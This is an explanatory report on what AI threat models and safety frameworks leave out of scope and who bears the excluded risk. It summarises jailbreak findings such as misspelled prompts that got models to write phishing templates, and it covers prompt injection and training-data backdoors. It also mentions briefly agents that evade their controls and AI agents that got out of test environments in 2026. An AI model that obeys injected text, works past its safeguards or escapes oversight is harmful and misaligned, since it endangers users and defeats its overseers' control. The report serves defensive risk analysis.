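# What AI threat models leave out of scope, and who ends up with the risk

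## Threat models and the ways they leave things out

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, and under which assumptions. Security engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software, and the people who build, buy and test AI systems now write them too. Every threat model leaves some attackers, components or failures out of scope, but someone still bears the risk from them.

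Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of how large language models react to disguised or misleading input, put five things out of scope:

- compromise of cloud infrastructure, hardware or operating systems
- floods of network traffic meant to knock a service offline
- poisoning of training data (planting harmful material in what a model learns from) and compromise of the supply chain
- load testing, or anything else that would degrade a provider's service
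- extracting or reverse-engineering the models, or getting around technical protections

Schwarz gives no reasons for these items, and they are of different kinds. Poisoned training data endangers anyone who uses the model, while load testing is something a researcher with a paid account on someone else's servers should not do.

Schwarz described 41 patterns of risky behaviour but tested only 32 of them, using only text and default settings, between 20 August and 10 September 2025. The tests covered DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and a small model that ran offline. In one test, Schwarz misspelled the telltale word when asking for a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over passwords or money). In 100 tries each, DeepSeek's model wrote a concrete template 77 times, Gemini 97 times and GPT-4o 99 times.

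A reader may conclude that these models, set up this way, in those three weeks, would usually write the email. A reader may also suspect that filters for forbidden words miss what a model can infer, and Schwarz offers the broader claims as hypotheses of this kind. Schwarz connected no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent with a mail account would have sent the message. They also don't show how secure the providers' data centres are or which product is safest overall. Schwarz did not look for poisoned training data, so the absence of any finding about it is no evidence that the data was clean.

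Even within the paper's scope, the results depended heavily on how the input was presented. When Schwarz presented an encoded sentence as a riddle, the three commercial models went beyond decoding it in 35, 8 and 24 of 100 runs each. When the same sentence was presented as code to analyse, they never did so in 300 runs. Nine of the 41 patterns have no experiment behind them, and Schwarz marks them as untested. They include "Unverified Trust Propagation", which is nearly the paper's title, and both patterns that concern agents and physical machines. For some related patterns, Schwarz simulated an image reader by giving the models the text it would have passed on. Although this would be hard to guess from the abstract alone, the evidence about trust between components is therefore part simulation and part argument.

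### The parts of a threat model

Suppose an electronics shop rents a language model from an AI developer. The shop writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to its order records and puts it on the shop's website as a chatbot.

The shop's *assets* are the things it wants to protect, such as order records and any discount rules in the system prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds users' safety and their trust in the answers, and warns that teams tend to under-protect such abstract assets. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), lists eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets, the results of validation tests and the model's parameters. The parameters include the weights, the numbers that make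 up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The shop can see its chatbot's inputs and outputs, but the developer holds the weights and the training data.

An *adversary* has a goal, some knowledge and some ability. The shop might worry about a customer who wants another customer's address, knows nothing about the model's internals and can only type messages. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this a black-box setting. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) contains a threat model for almost exactly this black-box situation. The defender controls the system prompt and the surrounding application, but not the weights. The attacker can send any message, change language and try again after a refusal, and succeeds only when the exact secret appears in a reply. This criterion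 makes the results easy to check, but it does not count partial leaks. A shop might still consider it a leak if its chatbot gave away half its discount rules. A threat model can therefore exclude a risk through how it measures success, as well as by listing the risk as out of scope.

A *trust boundary* is a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the defender trusts to different degrees. One runs between the customer's browser and the shop's server, another between the shop and the developer. Ordinary software treats what a customer types as data. A language model takes in the shop's instructions and the customer's words as a single stream so, as Microsoft points out, text from outside can work as a command. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker puts instructions in material the AI reads to get the AI to follow them. The line between the system prompt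 and the customer's message looks like any other on a diagram, but nothing inside the model reliably enforces it.

An *assumption* is a condition that must be true for a document's safety or security claim to hold. For instance, the shop assumes that the developer will keep serving the model the shop tested. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards, including the risk that an assumption fails. Microsoft treats some residual risk as normal in systems whose output varies between runs, and focuses on limiting the damage.

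### What an exclusion removes

A threat model can exclude an actor, a component, a kind of harm, or a stage of the life cycle.

The shop leaves out an actor if it plans for hostile customers but forgets its own support staff. Schwarz also leaves out insiders. No exclusion list in the paper mentions them, but the study defines the adversary as an outsider who uses only public interfaces, which excludes all providers' employees.

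Removing a component from a threat model also removes every attacker who would have come through it, so it usually leaves out more than it seems to. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), a framework for checking AI models for security flaws, covers the model files and limited tests of the running model. It leaves out tools, connectors, document stores and agents. For the shop, that would exclude the link to the order records, which contain the customers' addresses.

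A threat model can include every actor and component and still leave out a kind of harm. The shop might keep its records secret but have no plan for an outage, or for a chatbot that gives wrong advice about a swollen battery.

A threat model that leaves out one stage of the life cycle can miss the cause of harm at another. An attacker who tampers with a model before the shop rents it may build in a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour when a hidden trigger appears in the input. The shop's customers are then exposed to that behaviour. NIST describes making models robust to poisoning through the supply chain as "a critical open problem", so a shop that leaves training out of scope cannot assume that someone upstream has solved it.

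The four headings overlap. "Supply-chain compromise" on Schwarz's list removes suppliers as actors, their packages as components and much of what happens before release.

### Declared exclusions and silent omissions

A declared exclusion is an attacker, component, harm or stage that a document explicitly leaves out. A silent omission is a gap the document does not mention, so the reader cannot tell whether the author considered the risk and dropped it or never thought of it. Both can occur in one document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company framework that gives a reason for leaving out persuasion but none for leaving out loss of control over AI.

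Declared exclusions vary a good deal in quality. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks an AI agent's actions as it takes them, pairs each excluded threat with the kind of control needed to address it. It lists code review and security testing for bugs in the agent's tools, and staff training and separation of duties for attackers who persuade a human approver to say yes. This is much more useful than Schwarz's bare list, but it does not specify who must supply those controls. Schwarz's paper also has a second out-of-scope list near the end, which does not match the first. It adds tool use and live agents but omits model extraction.

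A lot of exclusion happens somewhere between the declared and the silent, through assumptions whose effect nobody spells out. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 96 threat models of a single system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students had written 91 of them and experts five. All used STRIDE, a common method in which the analyst takes each part of a system diagram and asks about six kinds of threat: faked identity, tampering, deniable actions, leaked information, loss of service and unearned privileges. (To save time, the participants concentrated on the first four.)

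The threat models contained 640 written assumptions. Their most common use was to exclude threats, which accounted for 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts'. Yet 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' gave only a condition and left the reader to work out how it affected the analysis. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" excludes every attack that begins with a stolen key. Van Landuyt and Joosen could not work out the purpose of 14 of the assumptions. The study covered one system and five experts, which is a weak basis for exact percentages in industry.

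Public evidence of what AI companies leave out of their threat models comes mainly from five kinds of document. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tracks and what safeguards they trigger. A vulnerability policy states which flaws a company wants outside researchers to report and which it will pay for. An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, so it is the best place to find out whether an assumption held.

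### Why something always has to go

A threat model with no exclusions would have to include an attacker who can do anything, and no defence holds against that attacker. A shop that uses an AI model, for example, cannot keep its system prompt secret from someone who controls the model developer's servers. Any true security claim therefore depends on some limit on what the attacker can do.

There can also be too many threats to analyze, a problem Van Landuyt and Joosen call threat explosion. If the shop's diagram has 12 parts, six kinds of threat give up to 72 combinations. Attackers also chain weaknesses together, and 72 items make 2,556 pairs, before counting longer chains. So *tractability* is a legitimate reason to narrow the scope, provided the author acknowledges the risk this leaves out. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* says that its narrow focus makes the checks easier to carry out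 and verify, but "under-approximates end-to-end risk".

*Another party may be better placed* to deal with the threat. The developer, unlike the shop, can inspect the weights. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, assumes that ordinary cybersecurity is already in place and mostly leaves out the theft of a model through a plain break-in. This division of labour is sensible if somebody is handling the ordinary cybersecurity. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that defenders often have little or no view into the AI components they buy or rent, and ask defenders to state and justify their assumptions about each one. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* marks who is primarily responsible for each of its principles. Under the code, developers who find a security threat they cannot resolve must tell the system's operators, who must tell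 end users. Without such a handover, two parties can each assume that a risk is the other's job, leaving it outside both their scopes.

*Negligible likelihood* is the reason that depends most on who gives it. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a shop with 5,000 conversations a day will see it about once every 200 days, while a developer whose model handles two billion a day will cause it 2,000 times a day. Microsoft makes this point about systems at global scale, and argues that severity alone should set priority, with likelihood deciding only the form of the response. That seems right for the developer, though it may be more than a small shop can manage.

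### Security scope and safety scope

Another problem with excluding a case because it is unlikely is that an attacker can bring it about on purpose. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will catch random corruption. It does nothing against someone who alters the message deliberately, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. To stop them, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. On this view, safety concerns unintended harm, security concerns deliberate attack, and each needs its own tools.

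In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. A system can be hazardous even when it works exactly as specified. Khlaaf concludes that security threat modelling is poorly suited to finding the harms an AI system causes, and that it belongs inside a broader safety assessment.

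The two fields also set the scope of their work differently. Security analysts assume limits on the attacker, while safety engineers limit the conditions of use. Khlaaf calls these conditions the operational design domain, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. The shop could define such a domain for its chatbot, such as questions in English about orders and returns, but its customers will still ask about other things. The developer has a harder problem because a general-purpose model has no defined domain, which Khlaaf argues makes its risks intractable to evaluate.

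In many cases the choice of definition hardly matters. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy with no attacker involved is a safety failure under either definition, and a security threat model that starts with the adversary will probably leave it out. A model that works against its operator's wishes is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives with software bugs, as failures without malice, but an agent that evades its controls looks much like an intruder to the defender, and tools designed for accidents may not stop it.

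The definitions conflict over misuse. Suppose someone deliberately tricks the shop's chatbot into writing a phishing email like the ones in Schwarz's test. Lin and colleagues would call this a security matter, because a person intended it. Khlaaf's definition makes it a safety matter, because the harm goes from the system to the person who receives the email. A safety team using the first definition and a security team using the second could each assign the case to the other. Vulnerability policies have their own categories. According to Schwarz's summary of OpenAI's bug bounty rules, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and harmful output earn no reward and go to a separate channel for model behaviour. Code that escapes its sandbox, the sealed-off space where it runs, counts as a security bug.

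## How an exclusion moves risk, and how to judge one

When a company's safety and security teams each leave a case to the other, the harm is as likely as before. Some exclusions turn out better, and a few make everyone safer, so it helps to work out how leaving a risk out of a document affects that risk.

### The arithmetic of a scoped claim

Suppose the electronics shop's threat model assumes that nobody on its support staff will hand over customer records. Call this assumption A. The harm the shop wants to avoid is that a criminal gets hold of customers' addresses and uses them. By the ordinary rules of probability:

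P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

P(harm | A) is the chance of harm given that assumption A holds. A threat model that takes A for granted can put a limit on only that term of the equation. It leaves out of scope how often A fails and how much harm follows when it does.

Here is an example with invented numbers. If the staff are all honest, the chance of harm over a year is 1%, because someone might still trick the chatbot. There is a 5% chance that an employee isn't honest, and in that case the chance of harm is 40%. The total is:

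(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 40%) = 0.95% + 2% = 2.95%

So the real risk is about three times the figure the shop's document supports, and about two thirds of it comes from the excluded branch. If the shop halves the chatbot's 1%, the total falls only to about 2.5%, a cut of 16%. A perfect chatbot would still leave 2%. Halving the chance of a dishonest employee, perhaps by letting fewer people open the records, would cut the total by a third.

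If the chance of a dishonest employee were instead one in a thousand, the excluded branch would contribute about 4% of the total risk, and the shop would be right to spend its time on the chatbot. With the same harm figures, the excluded branch contributes more than half of the total once that chance passes about 2.4%. A reader who has no idea what happens when A fails can assume that harm is then certain, which gives an upper limit of 5.95%. This limit is crude, but calculating it requires only one number that the document leaves out, the chance that A fails.

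The risk also grows with the number of assumptions. The 96 threat models that Van Landuyt and Joosen examined averaged between six and seven written assumptions each. If a threat model depends on seven independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails is about 7%. Real assumptions tend to fail together (a shop that has stopped vetting its staff has probably stopped checking its suppliers too), which makes a failure in a given year less likely but worse.

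*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to reports about catastrophes, with A as the claim that a report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one in a thousand chance of a flawed argument isn't pessimistic. The paper cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get.

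In general, doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, since a flawed argument might have overstated the danger. But when the stated probability is tiny, the estimate has hardly any room to fall, so doubt pushes it up. Doubt about a security assumption also tends to raise the estimate because of how such assumptions are chosen. People write down "Encryption keys are stored safely" because safe keys protect the system, so it would be odd if the failure of that assumption reduced the risk.

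*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's survey of how retail banking systems went wrong, describes a real case in which the excluded risk was the larger one. The designers of the banks' cryptography had prepared for technical attacks such as codebreaking, but most of the fraud came from implementation errors and management failures.

### Attackers choose the branch

The calculation above treats the chance that A fails as a fixed number. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can choose whether A fails.

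Suppose it costs an attacker $1,000 to get an address out of a shop's chatbot and $2,000 to get one by bribing a member of the support staff, whom the threat model leaves out. The attacker chooses the chatbot. The shop then improves the chatbot until tricking it costs $5,000, so the attacker switches to bribery. The shop can truthfully report that attacking its chatbot costs five times as much as before, but getting an address costs only twice as much. Raising the cost of tricking the chatbot to $50,000 would not make an address any more expensive to get, because the attacker could still bribe the staff for $2,000. The same reasoning applies if the attacker spends hours instead of money.

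How much the shop gains depends on the price of the path it left out:

| Cost of the excluded path | Attacker's cheapest option before | Attacker's cheapest option after | Gain from the work on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The attacker would never have targeted the chatbot if the excluded path was at 5, and excluding a path at 100 does the shop no harm.

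The safeguard is still useful when another path is open. An attacker who values an address at 15 will steal it at a price of 10 but not at 20, so the chatbot safeguard stops the theft even though bribery is still possible. An attacker who values the address at 30 will switch to bribery.

Switching can also undo the gain in the earlier calculation. Suppose the shop halves its in-scope figure from 1% to 0.5%, and some frustrated attackers turn to the staff instead. If this raises the chance that the assumption fails from 5% to 6.2%, the total is back at 2.95%. If the chance rises further, improving the chatbot has made the shop's customers less safe. The result depends on how many attackers switch, which is an empirical question.

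### Whether crime simply moves

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, which they call displacement, for decades. When the police or a shopkeeper makes a crime harder in one place, the offender may commit it somewhere else, at another time, against another target or by another method. But offenders may also overestimate how far the new measures reach and leave nearby targets alone, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

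Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances that make a crime easy. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started from more than 200 evaluations, 102 of which checked for displacement or diffusion. Many did so more than once, for a total of 574 checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was consistent with either effect. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

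A count like this doesn't show how much crime moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime displaced to other places with the crime prevented, and on average the measures prevented more crime than they displaced. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

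So the claim that risk merely moves is false as a general rule, though it may still be true of many attacks on computers. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that nearly half of the checks looked for movement to another place. Only 49 looked for a change of method, the kind of displacement that matters most to the shop, and 11 of those found it. The center also warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

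The same guide lists conditions that make displacement more likely. Offenders who want money are more likely to look for another target than those who act in anger, and career criminals are more persistent than casual ones. Most offenders stick to places and techniques they know. After banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell with no sign of a move to bank robbery, which takes different skills and more nerve. An attacker who wants the shop's customer records probably wants money, may do this for a living, and doesn't have to travel to try another route. Displacement therefore seems more likely here than with burglary, though we can't tell from these studies how much more.

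Online fraud offers some suggestive evidence. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore sorts losses reported to the FBI by who usually has to pay. Losses that fall on banks and other intermediaries dropped from $915 million in 2021 to $628 million in 2023, while losses that fall on victims rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion. Moore thinks many criminals moved to frauds that banks and platforms put less effort into stopping because the losses aren't theirs. The figures fit this account but don't track individual criminals from one fraud to another. Nearly two thirds of the rise in victims' losses came from investment fraud, which may have grown for other reasons. Customers whose banks have already refunded a stolen card payment also have less reason to report it to the FBI.

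### When an exclusion adds risk, moves it or changes nothing

Writing "out of scope" next to a risk has no effect on the risk itself. The effect comes from what people do afterwards.

Often they do nothing differently, and the risk stays as it was. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) gives the example of organizations with data centers in the northeastern United States, which may accept the risk of earthquakes because major ones are rare there and protection isn't worth the cost.

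An exclusion moves risk when attackers switch to the excluded path, or when a contract or policy makes someone else pay. NIST points out that transferring a risk, for instance by buying insurance, reduces neither the likelihood of the event nor its consequences.

An exclusion adds risk when it makes somebody less careful. A customer who reads that a chatbot is secure may type in things they would otherwise have kept private. The party with the best defenses may also stop using them once the losses fall on someone else. Moore retells Anderson's old comparison of cash machine fraud in America and Britain. American banks had to cover the fraud, while British banks could often make their customers cover it. Although the technology was much the same, British banks had higher fraud losses per head. Anderson's summary, in *The Threat*, is that security fails when one party guards a system and another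 bears the losses.

An exclusion can also reduce risk if it passes the work to someone who will do it better or frees the declarer to concentrate on what it does well. The benefit depends on whether someone else actually takes on the excluded work.

### Where the excluded risk ends up

A risk is best moved to a party that has agreed to take it, as an insurer does for a price. In NIST's example of risk sharing, an organization worried about terrorist attacks on its premises shares responsibility for that risk with another organization in the same building. Agreement matters less, though, if the party that agrees isn't the one that suffers. The shop can accept the risk of a leak or insure against it, but the addresses that would leak are its customers'.

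A risk can also fall on a party that doesn't know it bears it, or into a gap between two scopes. Both happened to Moore, a professor of computer security. In April 2024, a stranger sent him a request for $789.99 through PayPal. He paid because he misread a text message from his wife, who sometimes buys vintage goods online, as confirmation that she had bought something. The next evening, he learned that she hadn't. PayPal opened a case and closed it 18 minutes later, having established that nobody had broken into his account. Its process was built for stolen accounts and for disputes between honest buyers and sellers, not for fraudulent sellers. PayPal advised him to contact the seller. When he explained that the seller was the fraudster, PayPal sent him to his bank, which sent him back to PayPal.

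Neither company refunded him. Each had a defensible account of what its own process covered, and the loss fell on him, although he had no such process. PayPal's first messages didn't tell him to call his bank, even though the payment took more than 24 hours after that to clear and a quick call would probably have stopped it. Because he didn't know who held the risk, he missed the chance to act on it.

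Such arrangements are sometimes deliberate. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson argued that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about minimizing risk. Banks use them to pass liability to customers, companies use them to pass it to insurers or taxpayers, and departments within one organization use them to pass blame to each other.

Finally, the risk may return to the party that declared the exclusion. The shop can leave its support staff out of its threat model, but it still employs them, and its customers will hold it responsible if an employee sells their addresses. The data center owners likewise still bear the risk of earthquakes. This is often less of a problem than it sounds, because a party that bears the risk has a reason to reconsider the exclusion. But it may forget what it excluded, because a year later the people who set the security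 budget may have only the finished threat model, which doesn't mention the staff.

The risk from a single exclusion can fall on more than one party. After a data leak, for example, the insurer may pay the shop's costs while a customer has to move house.

### Assumptions as somebody's job

The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for certifying security products, include a procedure for assigning responsibility for excluded risks. A vendor that wants a certificate writes a Security Target, which lists the threats and the assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as a locked room, trained users or a network that outsiders can't reach. The vendor then sets separate objectives for the product and for its "operational environment", meaning everything around it. Every assumption must lead to at least one objective for the environment, and the vendor must show that meeting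 those objectives would make the assumption true.

In one of the standard's examples, an operating system vendor sets an objective for the environment that computers on an untrusted network can reach the product only through a particular file-transfer protocol. The buyer can meet it by installing a firewall, preferably one with its own certificate.

Evaluators check the product against its objectives, but they treat the assumptions as true and don't test them "in any way". A vendor may make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, so it can't assume that the product's own encryption works, and evaluators may spot assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product. According to the standard, evaluators don't assess the environment because its methods suit products and the way companies develop them, checking everything takes time and money, and some parts may already have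 passed their own evaluation.

A buyer can see from the objectives what they have to do, but the certificate provides no assurance that the buyer has done it or could. For example, one objective is that administrators don't behave maliciously, and the buyer might write penalties into administrators' contracts to discourage this. The Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) reproduces a definition according to which vendors typically assume that administrators follow the rules at all times. Penalties may make that more likely, but they can't guarantee it.

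Third-party components are a harder case. If there isn't enough evidence to evaluate one, it counts as part of the environment, and the vendor adds an objective that the component works as intended. That objective only restates the assumption as an instruction. If the shop's chatbot went through such an evaluation, the language model might well count as part of the environment. The shop would then have to ensure that the model works as intended, but would have no way to do so.

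### Contracts between components

Software researchers have a stricter version of the same idea, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract that pairs an assumption about its surroundings with a guarantee about its own behavior. The component meets its contract if it delivers the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. *Pacti* (2023) adopts this standard definition for a tool that combines such contracts.

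The contract is the statement "if A, then G", which is true whenever A is false. So when its assumption fails, a component can do anything without breaking its contract. The same applies to a company's security claim. If a company claims that "our chatbot protects your address, provided our staff are honest", and a dishonest employee sells the address, the claim is still true.

Researchers deal with this by requiring someone to discharge each assumption, which means proving that the rest of the system makes it true. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule, for a system of two components. If the first component is safe whenever an assumption A holds, and the second always makes A hold, the two together are safe. An exclusion in a threat model is like the first half of this argument, but often nobody shows that the rest of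 the system makes the assumption true.

The rule doesn't allow circular arguments, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the shop promises to filter out malicious instructions as long as the model flags them, and the developer promises that the model will flag them as long as the shop filters its input. If neither of them does anything, both have kept their promises, and every malicious instruction gets through. This is a gap between scopes written out as logic. (Some sound rules do permit circular reasoning, as *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) mentions, but they need extra conditions.)

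An exclusion can be useful when somebody else takes responsibility for what it leaves out. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a carmaker that has to show regulators that its emergency brakes keep the car far enough from the one in front. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate distances only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer only if there is no rain or snow. Outside those conditions, the manufacturers promise nothing and the carmaker is responsible. The system uses the middle of three distance readings, from the radar, the laser and a camera that has no guarantee. If any two readings are accurate, the middle one must be accurate too.

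Vin and colleagues therefore proved that the distance estimate is accurate wherever both guarantees apply, and used their tests for narrow vehicles and bad weather. One of their rules for combining the two parts is the equation from the start of this section, with the chance of success in place of the chance of harm. For the same amount of computing, they got a stronger guarantee than they could by testing the whole car at once. The case study is simplified and the tests were simulations, but the sensor makers' exclusions clearly helped, because the carmaker knew exactly where each guarantee stopped.

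Formally verified software also shows how assumptions fail, because so little goes wrong in the parts that the proofs cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, each with a computer-checked proof. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. All 16 came from false assumptions in the specifications, the proof tools, and the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a request always arrives in one piece. Another returned out-of-date results because its developers had assumed that the network never loses messages, but the one they used does.

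These were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code, so they may have undercounted bugs in, say, the operating system. A more recent case has the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes described setting another AI agent to attack the library in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes to be correct. It also found a crash in the library's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could trigger either bug. The runtime bug affected every version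 of Lean 4 released by then, so many people who had never heard of the compression library shared the risk that its proof excluded.

### Five questions to ask of an exclusion

None of these sources contains a general test for whether an exclusion is good. The five questions below are this report's own synthesis of their lessons and have no official standing.

1. Does the document state the exclusion, with a reason that someone else could check?
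2. Does a named party hold the risk, know that it does, and have the means to act?
3. Does anyone test or monitor the assumption?
4. Is the excluded path harder or rarer than the paths in scope?
5. What would reopen the exclusion?

An exclusion should be *stated* because a reader who doesn't know what A is will mistake P(harm | A) for P(harm). The reason for it has to be checkable because the person who writes the exclusion usually benefits from it. A reader can check "Earthquakes are rare here" but not "We consider this unlikely", and a safety framework that leaves out loss of control over AI without giving any reason provides even less information than the second statement.

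A good exclusion moves the risk to *a party with the means to act*, because a party that knows about a risk but can't act on it is in much the same position as one that doesn't know. Moore appeals to a principle from American law, that liability should go to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For fake invoices, this is usually the bank, which has seen thousands of them, while the victim has typically never seen one. Moore acknowledges that the principle has limits. A money-transfer firm often can't tell what a payment is for, so making it responsible might not prevent much.

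*Testing or monitoring* an assumption gives evidence about P(not A), the probability that the assumption is false, which a scoped document leaves out. The developers who assumed that requests arrive in one piece could have learned in an afternoon of testing that this was false.

The attacker who switched to bribery is the reason to compare an excluded path with *the paths in scope*. For deliberate attacks, the comparison is of how much money and effort each path takes, and for accidents, of how often each one happens. The shop can do this without exact figures, because it only has to judge whether bribing an employee is easier than tricking the chatbot, and many shopkeepers could answer that straight away.

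*Reopening* matters because the answers to the other questions go out of date. NIST advises organizations to set thresholds in advance and to review the original assessment when monitoring shows that one has been crossed. An incident is the most obvious trigger, as when AI agents got out of companies' test environments in 2026, but it is also the most damaging. A new supplier, tool or model could also trigger a review. For the earthquake exclusion, the trigger is a decision to build a data center in California.

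The questions matter more in some cases than in others, and an exclusion can fail one and still be sound. The laser manufacturer's exclusion does badly on rarity, because rain is common, but it is defensible because the carmaker knows about the exclusion and can test for rain. Earthquakes are so rare that excluding them requires less of whoever holds the risk. An exclusion becomes a problem when the excluded path is easy and nobody able to guard it is responsible for doing so. The network assumption that Fonseca and colleagues uncovered met both conditions, because networks often lose messages and the developers hadn't noticed they were assuming otherwise.

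### Whether such a test ever ends

A security engineer might object that this defeats the purpose of an exclusion. The author left the risk out because there were too many to analyze, and now has to analyze it anyway. Testing an assumption also requires further assumptions, such as that the test works, and presumably somebody should test those too.

Answering the questions takes less work than the first complaint implies. Stating who has the risk and how anyone would notice if the assumption failed takes much less effort than fully analyzing the excluded path. A document with seven assumptions needs 35 short answers, whereas the shop's small diagram had 72 possible threats and therefore 2,556 pairs of threats.

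Checking can also be selective. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the places where the proved code met the unproved code, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They might do worse on a new system, since Fonseca and colleagues designed them after finding the bugs. Still, the result suggests that the assumptions worth checking are concentrated at these boundaries.

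The regress is real, but ignoring it leaves out less risk at each step. Ord and colleagues make this point about flawed arguments. No new argument can remove all doubt, but an independent one reduces it, and what is left may be small enough to accept, given the stakes. The shop's excluded branch contributed a 2% risk. Suppose the shop starts reviewing who has opened which records, and the review catches nine out of ten dishonest employees before they do any harm. The risk from that branch falls to 0.2%. A second review, to catch those the first one missed, might bring it down to 0.02%, a reduction of 0.18 percentage points. Halving the risk from the chatbot would remove almost half a point, so after the first review the shop should go back to working on the chatbot.

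## What AI companies' safety documents leave out

The developer that rents a model to the electronics shop also has threat models, and their largest exclusions are whole kinds of harm. A developer typically promises in its safety framework to track two to four severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It makes no such promise about other harms, and it usually doesn't explain how it chose which risks to track.

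### How companies justify their exclusions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% if it only acknowledged the criterion, and 25% to 100% for fuller treatment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

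SaferAI's criterion 1.1.2 scores how well a company justifies leaving risks out of its framework. To score well, the company has to support each exclusion with published research, its own threat modeling if it shows the work, or named outside experts and their reasons. The criterion makes up only 5% of the overall score, but it also affects the neighboring criterion, which scores how many risks a framework covers. SaferAI was willing not to mark a company down there for a missing risk if the company had justified leaving it out.

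| Score | Company | Justification for what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI | Five criteria for tracking a risk, but no account of which ones the excluded risks fail |
| 25% | Anthropic | Reasons for persuasion and cyberattacks, none for loss of control |
| 25% | G42 | Named advisers and two general grounds, impact and ease of measurement |
| 10% | Meta | Criteria for tracking a risk, with the same gap as OpenAI's |
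| 10% | Google DeepMind | A remark that its work on misalignment is exploratory |
| 10% | Cohere | An argument that research on catastrophic risks is immature |
| 10% | NVIDIA | Minimal acknowledgement |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | None |

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, got a low score for a fairly specific argument. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps that lead to harm, and that they don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Readers could check both claims, but Cohere doesn't name the studies and, as SaferAI points out, doesn't say what would change its mind. SaferAI puts a high burden of proof on any company that leaves out an established risk.

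SaferAI has a stake in one of the scores because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, as it discloses. On this criterion, it commends G42 partly for naming the outside groups that helped choose its risks, and SaferAI was one of those groups.

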